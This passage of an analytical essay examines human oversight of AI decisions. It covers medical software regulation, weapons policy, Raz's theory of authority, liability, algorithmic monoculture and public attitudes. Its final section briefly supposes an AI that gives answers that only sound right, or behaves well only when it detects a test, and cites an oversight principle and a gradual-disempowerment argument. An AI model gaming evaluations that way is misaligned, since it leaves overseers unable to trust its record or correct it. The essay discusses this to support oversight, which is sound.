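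An employer that wants to avoid California's privacy rules therefore has an incentive to pay for more reading time, which may be what the regulator hoped for. It also has an incentive to claim that 72 seconds is enough. Under the AI Act, the extra time wouldn't change the classification, so the employer would have to provide it to meet the oversight duties.

### Medical software that informs or directs

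American medical law makes a doctor's ability to check the software part of the test. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
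- It supports a health professional or gives her recommendations.
- It lets her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them.

The condition about review determines whether the doctor or the regulator does the checking. Suppose a program recommends a lower dose of a drug because a patient's kidneys are working poorly, and shows the blood test and guideline it used. The doctor may notice that the test is three months old and that a newer one is normal. If the program gave only the dose, she couldn't find the mistake without redoing the work. In that case, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can require the developer to show that the program is safe and effective.

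The hospital program that looks for lung cancer fails the condition about images, so it is a medical device even if it only outlines a shadow and leaves the rest to the radiologist. The pancreatic cancer program REDMOD is a device for the same reason, and no doctor could review its texture measurements anyway. A medical device can still direct care. For example, the FDA authorised IDx-DR to diagnose diabetic eye disease without a specialist after a trial tested its accuracy.

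In 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the exemption strictly. It considered that software giving a specific diagnosis or treatment, instead of a set of options, went beyond supporting the doctor and moved towards directing her. It took the same view of software for urgent decisions, because a doctor with no time to review a recommendation is more likely to accept it.

The FDA relaxed part of this in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. This may be less risky than it sounds, because a list of options doesn't necessarily make a doctor think harder. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice far more often when GPT-4 listed five diagnoses than when it gave only one.

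Language models make the condition about review harder to apply. A model can write a clear explanation for any recommendation, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached it. A doctor can check whether the stated facts are true and support the recommendation, but she can't be sure that she has seen everything that influenced it.

### Weapons and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

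US military policy doesn't set a fixed level of human control over weapons. Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. The US government explained in 2018 that the appropriate level can vary between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. People can exercise this judgment when they decide where, when and how to use a weapon that will then select targets by itself, so they don't have to approve each target.

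The directive relies more heavily on approval of the whole system. Senior officials must approve any weapon within its scope that can select and attack targets without further human action, once before formal development and again before the military fields it. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review for urgent military need, but the department must now notify Congress of any waiver. The directive also requires realistic testing against adversaries who try to defeat the weapon. These rules put much of the responsibility on the institution that adopts the weapon, which has time to examine evidence, rather than on an operator who may have only seconds to act.

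### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, argues that governments should do something similar with algorithms in general. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some emphasised that officials kept their discretion, and some required human involvement to be meaningful. He argues that all three approaches have the same two flaws.

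Policies that require officials to oversee government algorithms have two flaws. The first is that people can't do what the policies expect of them. They follow wrong advice, reject right advice and often fail to correct an algorithm's biases. The second flaw follows from the first. A government may adopt an otherwise unacceptable algorithm because an official will supposedly catch its mistakes. If she can't, the policy creates a false sense of safety. It also exposes her to blame for the algorithm's errors, while the agency that bought it and the company that built it can point to her as the safeguard.

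Johannes Walter, an economic researcher, makes a similar complaint, quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* from the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea," he said, adding that they stop worrying about the AI once they know someone is overseeing it.

The evidence supports a somewhat weaker claim than Green's, that human overseers catch some errors but their oversight can still be far too weak to justify using a system. In Michigan, fraud findings with some staff involvement were wrong about half as often as fully automated ones, although the staff may have had easier cases. Nearly half of the findings with staff involvement were still wrong, so an agency could not have kept a promise to the public that its staff would prevent false accusations.

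Green proposes replacing reliance on individual overseers with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and give evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public and its representatives would then review this justification and decide whether to let the agency use the algorithm.

Michigan's agency could have met the requirement for evidence with a small test. It could have run MiDAS on several hundred old cases whose correct outcomes it knew, given the resulting accusations to staff, and counted how many false ones they rejected. If staff had missed a large share of the false accusations, the agency would have found out before anyone lost a tax refund.

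The AI Act includes parts of this approach. Before public bodies first use many kinds of high-risk AI system, they must assess how the system will affect people's fundamental rights and describe how they will carry out human oversight. But they don't have to test whether the overseers catch errors, and the public has no vote on the result.

Democratic approval also has weaknesses. Australia's elected government adopted Robodebt and had a budgetary reason to keep it. Green's process might still have helped, because the public would have had a chance to question the calculation before the letters went out. But a legislature that reviewed every algorithm in government would soon have too many to examine carefully, like a radiologist with too many images. It would probably have to reserve full review for the systems that could do the most harm.

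Another reply is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price identify several others, such as giving reasons for a decision, taking responsibility for it or slowing the process down. They argue that lawmakers should state which of these jobs they want the person to do and design the rest of the system so that she can do it. Someone who is poor at spotting errors in a benefits calculation may still be good at listening to a claimant and explaining what happened. This answers part of Green's criticism, but it doesn't justify a policy that relies on her to find the errors.

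In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) accepts that human oversight is unreliable but thinks both the research and the AI Act focus too narrowly on one person and one machine. Banks draws on studies of expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law to argue that professionals develop their judgement through contact with other people. A doctor's ability to oversee an AI would then depend on her relationships with colleagues, the system's developers and the patients her decisions affect.

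On this account, AI can weaken oversight by replacing those contacts. A doctor who gets a confident answer from a program may not ask the colleague who would have disagreed. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that agreed with them. Professionals who get used to such agreement may become less willing to accept criticism, and so worse at the disagreement that oversight requires.

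Banks's remedies include keeping up professional relationships even when they involve conflict, and having professionals work with developers on a system's data, design and monitoring. These are compatible with Green's proposal, since an agency could present them as part of the oversight it wants to justify. Banks doesn't test whether they would help people catch more errors. A hospital could test this by planting known errors in an AI's advice and comparing doctors who discuss doubtful cases with colleagues against doctors who work alone.

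## If AI is more accurate, should it have the authority to decide?

The case for letting a more accurate AI decide routine matters is good if people agree on what counts as an error and someone can check the results. It is weaker when a decision involves conflicting values, when the person affected needs reasons she can challenge, or when nobody can tell whether the AI was right. But people who can overrule an accurate AI often make its decisions worse.

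The argument for making AI output binding runs as follows:

1. In this class of cases, the AI makes fewer errors than the people who would otherwise decide.
2. What matters most in these cases is making fewer errors.
3. When people can override the AI, they add more errors than they remove.
4. Therefore the AI's output should be binding.

The claims about accuracy and overrides are often both true. Both were true for most of the bail judges Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied, and for the doctor in an earlier example, who would have made 30 fewer errors by accepting every answer from the AI.

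The argument applies only to tasks where the AI is more accurate than people. In one experiment, people were worse than the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews but better at identifying birds, so the argument would apply only to the reviews.

### Raz's account of authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority gives the argument some support. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he asks what could justify anyone in submitting to another's will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out his answer, the normal justification thesis. Under this thesis, one person normally has authority over another if the second is likely to act better on the reasons she already has by treating the first person's instructions as binding than by deciding for herself.

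A doctor, for example, already has reason to give her patients the right treatment. If she would do so more often by following a program than by using her own judgement, the thesis seems to imply that the program has authority over her choice. Raz adds that an authority's instructions should reflect the reasons that already apply to the person being instructed. Software that ranks patients by cost does not meet this requirement for a doctor who wants to find the sickest.

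Raz also holds that a binding instruction replaces a person's own reasons for and against the action, rather than being weighed alongside them. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, compares this to a court's verdict, which settles a dispute so that the parties can't argue it again. If the program has already taken a shadow on an X-ray into account, a radiologist who weighs the shadow alongside the program's answer counts it twice.

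Authority of this kind binds only the people who would do better by obeying, and only on the matters where they would. A bail algorithm might therefore have authority over the nine judges in ten who did worse when they overrode it, but not over the tenth. A court would have trouble applying this rule, since it would first have to find out which judges did worse.

Raz makes an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. The encyclopedia's example is a team of government psychologists who could direct a man towards better friendships than he would choose himself. He should still choose his own friends, and the same would be true if an AI were directing him instead.

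The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that good judgement doesn't give anyone the right to command. A financial adviser may know much better than her client how to invest the client's money. The client would be unwise to ignore her, but he owes her no obedience and she has no standing to demand it. Raz could reply that the adviser's recommendations apply only to people who want to be richer, or that investing is another matter people may settle for themselves.

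Accuracy alone does not give an AI the authority to decide. Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, uses Raz's distinction between a theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, and a practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. An accurate AI is a theoretical authority. To make its output binding, an organisation needs a further right, such as a hospital's right to set rules for its staff. The AI then has only the authority that the hospital gives it, and the hospital can withdraw that authority.

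### Overrides in clear cases

Whether overrides add errors depends on when people may override. Suppose an AI decides 1,000 cases and gets 900 right. If staff can overrule it whenever they disagree, they might do so 100 times and be right 40 times, which raises the number of errors from 100 to 120. If they can overrule it only when they find a definite mistake, such as another person's records in the file, they might do so ten times and be right eight times, which lowers the number of errors to 94.

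*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) suggests keeping a power to override when the data contain errors or a case has unusual features. Raz similarly advises people to depart from a rule in clear cases and otherwise not reconsider it, because reconsidering it in every case would defeat its purpose. *Against Deference to Authority* goes further and argues that a habit of obeying the state, which people can break when necessary, would probably lead to better results than treating the state's instructions as excluding their own reasons.

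People overestimate how often a case is clear. An organisation can test this by recording the reason for each override and later comparing the results. If the overrides do more harm than good, it can narrow the permitted reasons before abolishing overrides altogether. Poor overrides are therefore a weaker reason to make the AI's output binding than they first appear.

### Choosing the target and weighing errors

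Someone has to decide what counts as an error and how bad each kind is before anyone can say that an AI makes fewer errors. The hospital program from the first section missed 2 of 20 cancers and raised 98 false alarms, making 100 errors in 1,000 X-rays. With a higher threshold, it might miss 8 cancers and raise 40 false alarms, making 48 errors. That would prevent 58 false alarms but miss six more cancers. If missing a cancer is more than about ten times as bad as a false alarm, the lower threshold is better, even though it produces about twice as many errors.

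How much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm is a value judgement that data can't settle, and so is the choice of what to predict. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms aren't ready to handle and may never be. They add that relying on what an organisation can count may change the decision itself. For example, a school that selects pupils by predicted exam results no longer considers which pupils would gain most from going there.

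The best reply is that people can make these judgements in advance. A hospital's doctors and patients could agree that one missed cancer is as bad as 20 false alarms, and the program could apply that weight to everyone. This may be fairer than letting each radiologist use her own unstated weight. Outsiders could also criticise the agreed weight before it affects anyone.

The reply works well for a screening threshold, because the same weight can reasonably apply to thousands of patients, but less well when the right weight depends on the person. One patient may accept a dangerous operation for a chance of two more years, while another would prefer six months at home. An AI could ask patients about their priorities and predict the results of each option, but a hospital that made the AI's choice binding would be overruling patients about their own lives.

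People may also discover what they value only when they meet an unexpected case. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes that people should have a right to be treated as exceptions. It says that whether a rule respects this right depends on how far the rule considers the individual, how uncertain it is and how much harm an error would do. A rule that keeps people in jail needs much more evidence about the particular person than a rule that recommends films, which can treat people as averages.

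Human decisions may not meet this standard either. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* found that simple decision trees using a few facts could accurately model judges' bail decisions. A defendant who insists on a human judge might therefore still be judged by a checklist, with fewer items than the AI's. The judge can respond to something that no checklist includes, but the accuracy of the decision trees suggests that this rarely changes the decision.

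### Responsibility for mistakes

When a doctor makes a serious mistake, the patient can hold her to account. It's less clear whom to blame for a mistake by an AI whose output is binding. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People are normally responsible for a machine because they can control it or at least predict what it will do. But a learning system's behaviour depends on its data in ways its manufacturer and operator may be unable to predict. Matthias argued that it would be unjust to blame them for what they couldn't control, which may leave nobody responsible.

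Requiring a person to approve each decision can assign blame without giving anyone control. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of technology, called such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. A radiologist who has one minute per image and signs the program's drafts is in this position.

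The responsibility gap therefore counts against nominal human approval as well as binding AI decisions, because giving formal authority to someone who lacks effective authority does not close the gap.

Another proposal is to make the organisation that deploys the system liable for the harm, whether or not it could have predicted the particular error. The organisation chose to use the system, gains from the savings and can buy insurance. Liability also gives it a reason to look for errors. Suppose a wrong refusal costs a loan applicant $5,000, and a check that would catch the mistake costs $200. Having to pay for the harm would give the lender a financial incentive, which it otherwise lacks, to check any refusal with more than a 4% chance of being wrong.

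Compensation doesn't meet every need that blame does, since a family may want someone to admit fault. Liability is also ineffective when victims don't know that an error has harmed them. Executives can still be responsible for what they controlled, such as launching a system without testing it or ignoring complaints. Robodebt, for example, went ahead despite legal advice against its method.

### Legitimacy, reasons and appeal

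A public decision can be correct and still lack legitimacy, meaning the standing that entitles a government to impose it. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. He compares the case for it to an older argument for giving power to experts. If politics has right answers and some group is better at finding them, decisions would seem more legitimate when that group makes them. The argument from accuracy, applied to government, is the same argument with an algorithm in place of the experts.

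Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on procedures as well as results. He argues that a court concerned only with results could justify treating witnesses cruelly whenever this produced more accurate verdicts, while a respectful process that led to terrible decisions would be beyond criticism if only procedures mattered. He worries most about opacity, because people cannot properly take part in decisions whose basis they can't understand. He is pessimistic about the remedies, since he thinks refusing to use the algorithms would be morally undesirable, but that it is hard to use them and still preserve participation. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, similarly argues that good results can't fully explain a democracy's authority.

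In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) replies that opacity, though not wrong in itself, makes a government illegitimate when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations to the public. An algorithm doesn't seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense, so Volkov concludes that critics need a different argument. They could demand an explanation from the agency instead. A benefits office owes claimants an explanation whether it uses a clerk or a program, even if it has bought a program it can't explain.

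The strongest criticism of a general right to a human decision comes from the legal scholar Aziz Huq. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers four possible grounds for the right:

- Human decisions might be more accurate across the population.
- People have an interest in taking part and giving their reasons.
- A machine might not consider the individual or give reasons for its decision.
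- Machine decisions might have harmful effects on society, such as changes in who holds power.

Huq finds that none of them justifies the right in general. People already take part in machine decisions by choosing the data and the target, so the dispute is mostly about when they take part. He would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would include protections for privacy, equality and fair procedure. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarizes his aim as improving the machines rather than replacing them with people.

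Huq says governments shouldn't use a machine if there is no suitable quantity for it to predict, or if the decision requires a moral judgement. These exceptions could cover many decisions. Deciding whether to remove a child from her parents, for example, requires both a prediction about harm and a judgement about how much risk justifies separating a family.

Huq also warns that individual appeals can increase errors. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives his example of wealthy parents who appeal against low grades that their children deserved. Suppose an algorithm gives 50 of 1,000 students a grade that is too low, and 100 students appeal, including 20 of the 50. If reviewers raise the grades of 18 of those 20 and 20 of the other 80 who appealed, they correct 18 errors and create 20. Huq therefore prefers reviews of the whole system, which could also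 help the 30 students with wrong grades who didn't appeal.

But appeals do more than correct errors. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that people would still need explanations and a way to challenge decisions even if AI were more reliable, because these practices show who has authority, expose assumptions and let people revise the rules. If a system classified every benefit claim correctly under a rule that claimants thought was unjust, checking its accuracy would give them no chance to object to the rule. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) likewise treats accuracy in public agencies as necessary, but not enough without reasons, participation and review.

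Requiring an AI to explain its decisions may restrain it very little. According to *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), the law requires reasons mainly to restrain human decision-makers, who feel social pressure to justify themselves. A judge who can't write a respectable reason for a ruling may change the ruling. A language model is under no comparable pressure and can write a respectable reason for almost anything.

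Another advantage of algorithms is that people can test them by rerunning a decision with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a human official's judgement. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes giving people a right to run such tests. If an applicant scored 0.73 and needed 0.80, for example, she could have the system recalculate her score without a late payment that she disputes. If the result is 0.82, the payment decided the case, and she knows what to contest. Companies wouldn't have to reveal how their software works, and a licensed representative would run the tests for the most sensitive decisions.

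*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) accepts that the strongest objection to its position is that a well-designed algorithm can be more consistent than a bureaucracy and easier to inspect and contest. It still argues that some governing decisions must remain with people, because authority has to be traceable to a human being. It also argues that the better a system performs, the less anyone can meaningfully second-guess it. Applicants would still have a formal right of appeal, but reviewers would have little basis for disagreeing with the AI unless the applicant could bring new facts or challenge the rule itself.

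### Many decisions by one system

An AI that improves each organisation's decisions can still make the overall result worse if every organisation uses it. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of reliable borrowers. If they made their mistakes independently, almost no reliable borrower would be refused by all ten. If they all switch to one system that wrongly refuses only 8%, each lender makes fewer mistakes, but 8% of reliable borrowers can't get a loan anywhere. (Real lenders use similar records and already share some mistakes, so the change would be smaller.)

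Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that sharing an algorithm can also hurt the organisations that use it. In their model, competing firms hire from the same applicants. A simplified version has two firms and three applicants, only one of whom is good. A coin flip decides which firm hires first, and the other chooses from the remaining two.

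| Who ranks the applicants | Good applicant first | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared AI | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Each firm's own recruiter | 50% | 30% | 20% |

If both firms use the AI, they hire the top two applicants on the same list, so one of them hires the good applicant 80% of the time. If they use their own recruiters, the first firm hires her 50% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm's recruiter ranks her above the other remaining applicant 65% of the time. One of the firms therefore hires her 82.5% of the time (50% + 50% × 65%).

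Together, the firms do better with the less accurate recruiters because the second recruiter can correct the first one's mistake. Yet before the coin flip, each firm can raise its own chance of hiring the good applicant by switching to the AI, from 38% to 40% if the other firm uses the AI, and from about 41% to about 48% if the other uses its own recruiter. Both may therefore switch and end up worse off. A single firm could not detect this by testing the AI's accuracy.

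The effect depends on how accurate the AI is, and a sufficiently accurate one would outperform the two recruiters even if both firms used it. Sharing a system also means that one correction can fix an error for every user. Firms could keep some of both advantages by using different systems, but only if those systems make different mistakes, and models trained on similar data may make the same ones.

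### What people want from AI advice

Studies of public attitudes find a mild preference for people over AI, though this preference varies a great deal with the situation. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found that responses to AI were on average 0.21 standard deviations less favourable than responses to people. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to a person would be more favourable than one to an AI about 56% of the time.

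Part of the variation depends on whether people have to act on the advice. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis in which people generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but showed no significant preference when they only evaluated it as bystanders. The preference for human advice was also weaker when the decision mattered little to them personally. A survey that asks the public to rate an AI's medical advice may therefore overestimate how willing patients are to follow it.

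MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports another meta-analysis, covering more than 160 studies and 80,000 participants. People preferred AI only if they thought it was more capable than a person and the task didn't need a personal approach. They tended to accept its sales forecasts but not its skin cancer diagnoses, although AI can match people at both. A recruiter and an applicant may disagree about a hiring tool because screening CVs is routine for the recruiter but very personal for the applicant.

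In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people care more about an adviser's decisions or its reasoning. A questionnaire measured the values of 121 participants. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children, with replies from three AI advisers. For someone who puts family first, the replies might be:

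| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares her reasons only | Take the promotion | The money will help her care for her children | 40% |
| Shares both | Keep the family time | Being present is how she cares for them | 31% |
| Shares her decision only | Keep the family time | It leaves her free for a bigger offer later | 29% |

Participants most often chose to consult the adviser that used their own values to argue against the decision they seemed to favour. They may have wanted to hear the best case against their initial view. However, the researchers inferred which decision each participant favoured from the questionnaire and didn't ask what they would do, so some participants may already have agreed with the adviser's recommendation.

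That preference disappeared when participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks. They were also less willing to use any adviser the more authority it had. They declined all three in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% about drafting a message and 38% about letting an AI act for them. The 12% and 38% figures are for the same six tasks, including sending an apology and screening job candidates, so harder tasks can't explain the increase between them. The choices were hypothetical, and people might delegate more readily if it saved them real work.

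These preferences count against treating accuracy as the only thing that matters, especially in decisions about a person's own life. They are weaker evidence about what a government should do for everyone. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from the community, the city returned to human judgment and found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Residents may have had good reasons to distrust officials, but the change meant more of them had to wait for safe pipes.

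### Work that people cannot check

The argument so far depends on someone being able to measure the AI's accuracy. As AI takes on harder work, people may be unable to tell whether an economic plan or a long piece of research is sound. They would then have to rely on the AI's record in cases they can check, which may be a poor guide to the work they can't.

The cases people can check are usually easier than the ones they can't, or at least different. A perfect record on 500 one-month forecasts limits the likely error rate for similar forecasts, but it is little evidence of accuracy over 30 years. Rewarding an AI for answers people approve of teaches it to be right if they can recognise mistakes, but otherwise it rewards answers that only sound right. And an AI that can distinguish tests from real work might behave well only in the tests.

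People can check an AI's work without following every step. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof regardless of how an AI found it. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) accepts that doctors can tolerate an opaque system if randomised trials establish its accuracy, but points out that many systems predict human behaviour in settings too sensitive or complex for such trials. Researchers can also test how well supervision works when the supervisor knows less than the AI. They have non-experts supervise the AI on questions that experts can answer, then ask the experts to score the results. This method can't cover questions that no expert can answer.

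Raz wrote that "to exist authorities must be knowable", a line Kirby (2017) quotes in *The Service Conception*. By this standard, an AI has no authority over people who can't reliably tell whether its instructions would serve them better than their own judgement, even if the instructions would. Kirby finds that other parts of Raz's work imply the opposite. Placani doubts that people can ever have the required knowledge, and argues that they may know only that it makes sense to act as if the authority were legitimate. Even this weaker position requires some evidence that the AI is reliable at the task.

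In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development, because imperfect training may give a model mistaken beliefs or flawed values. Such oversight doesn't require a person to make every decision. A hospital could let a model decide which scans need a second reader, as long as people could correct or stop it.

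A simple calculation shows why that power matters. Suppose that letting an AI decide a set of cases prevents 30 errors if it works as intended, and there is a 5% chance that it has a hidden flaw. The expected benefit is 0.95 × 30, or 28.5 errors prevented. Delegating is then worthwhile unless the flaw would cause more than 570 extra errors before someone stopped it. People might notice the flaw after a few dozen errors if they can check the AI's work, but they might never notice it if they can't.

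In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a broader case for keeping human authority. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions will have less need to respond to them, and competition will push each institution to keep replacing them. This could happen without any AI seizing power. Delegating each decision to AI could improve it, while the public gradually lost the means to change course. As with the firms that share a hiring algorithm, tests of individual decisions wouldn't reveal the problem.

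The argument is speculative, because no society has replaced people to this extent. It is also unclear from the argument how much human involvement would be enough. A radiologist who overrules a more accurate program probably does nothing to preserve democracy, but her mistakes harm her patients. If an AI would make 20 errors per 1,000 cases and people make 50, a health service that decides a million cases a year by human judgement makes 30,000 more errors than it would by using the AI. Those errors harm actual patients, while keeping human authority reduces the chance of a disaster that might never occur.

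The two concerns often apply to different decisions. A health service gives up little control by letting an AI sort scans if it can check the results and switch the AI off. It gives up much more by letting the AI set the service's goals or choose the standards for judging the AI's own work, and a good record at sorting scans would be little evidence that the AI could do either well.
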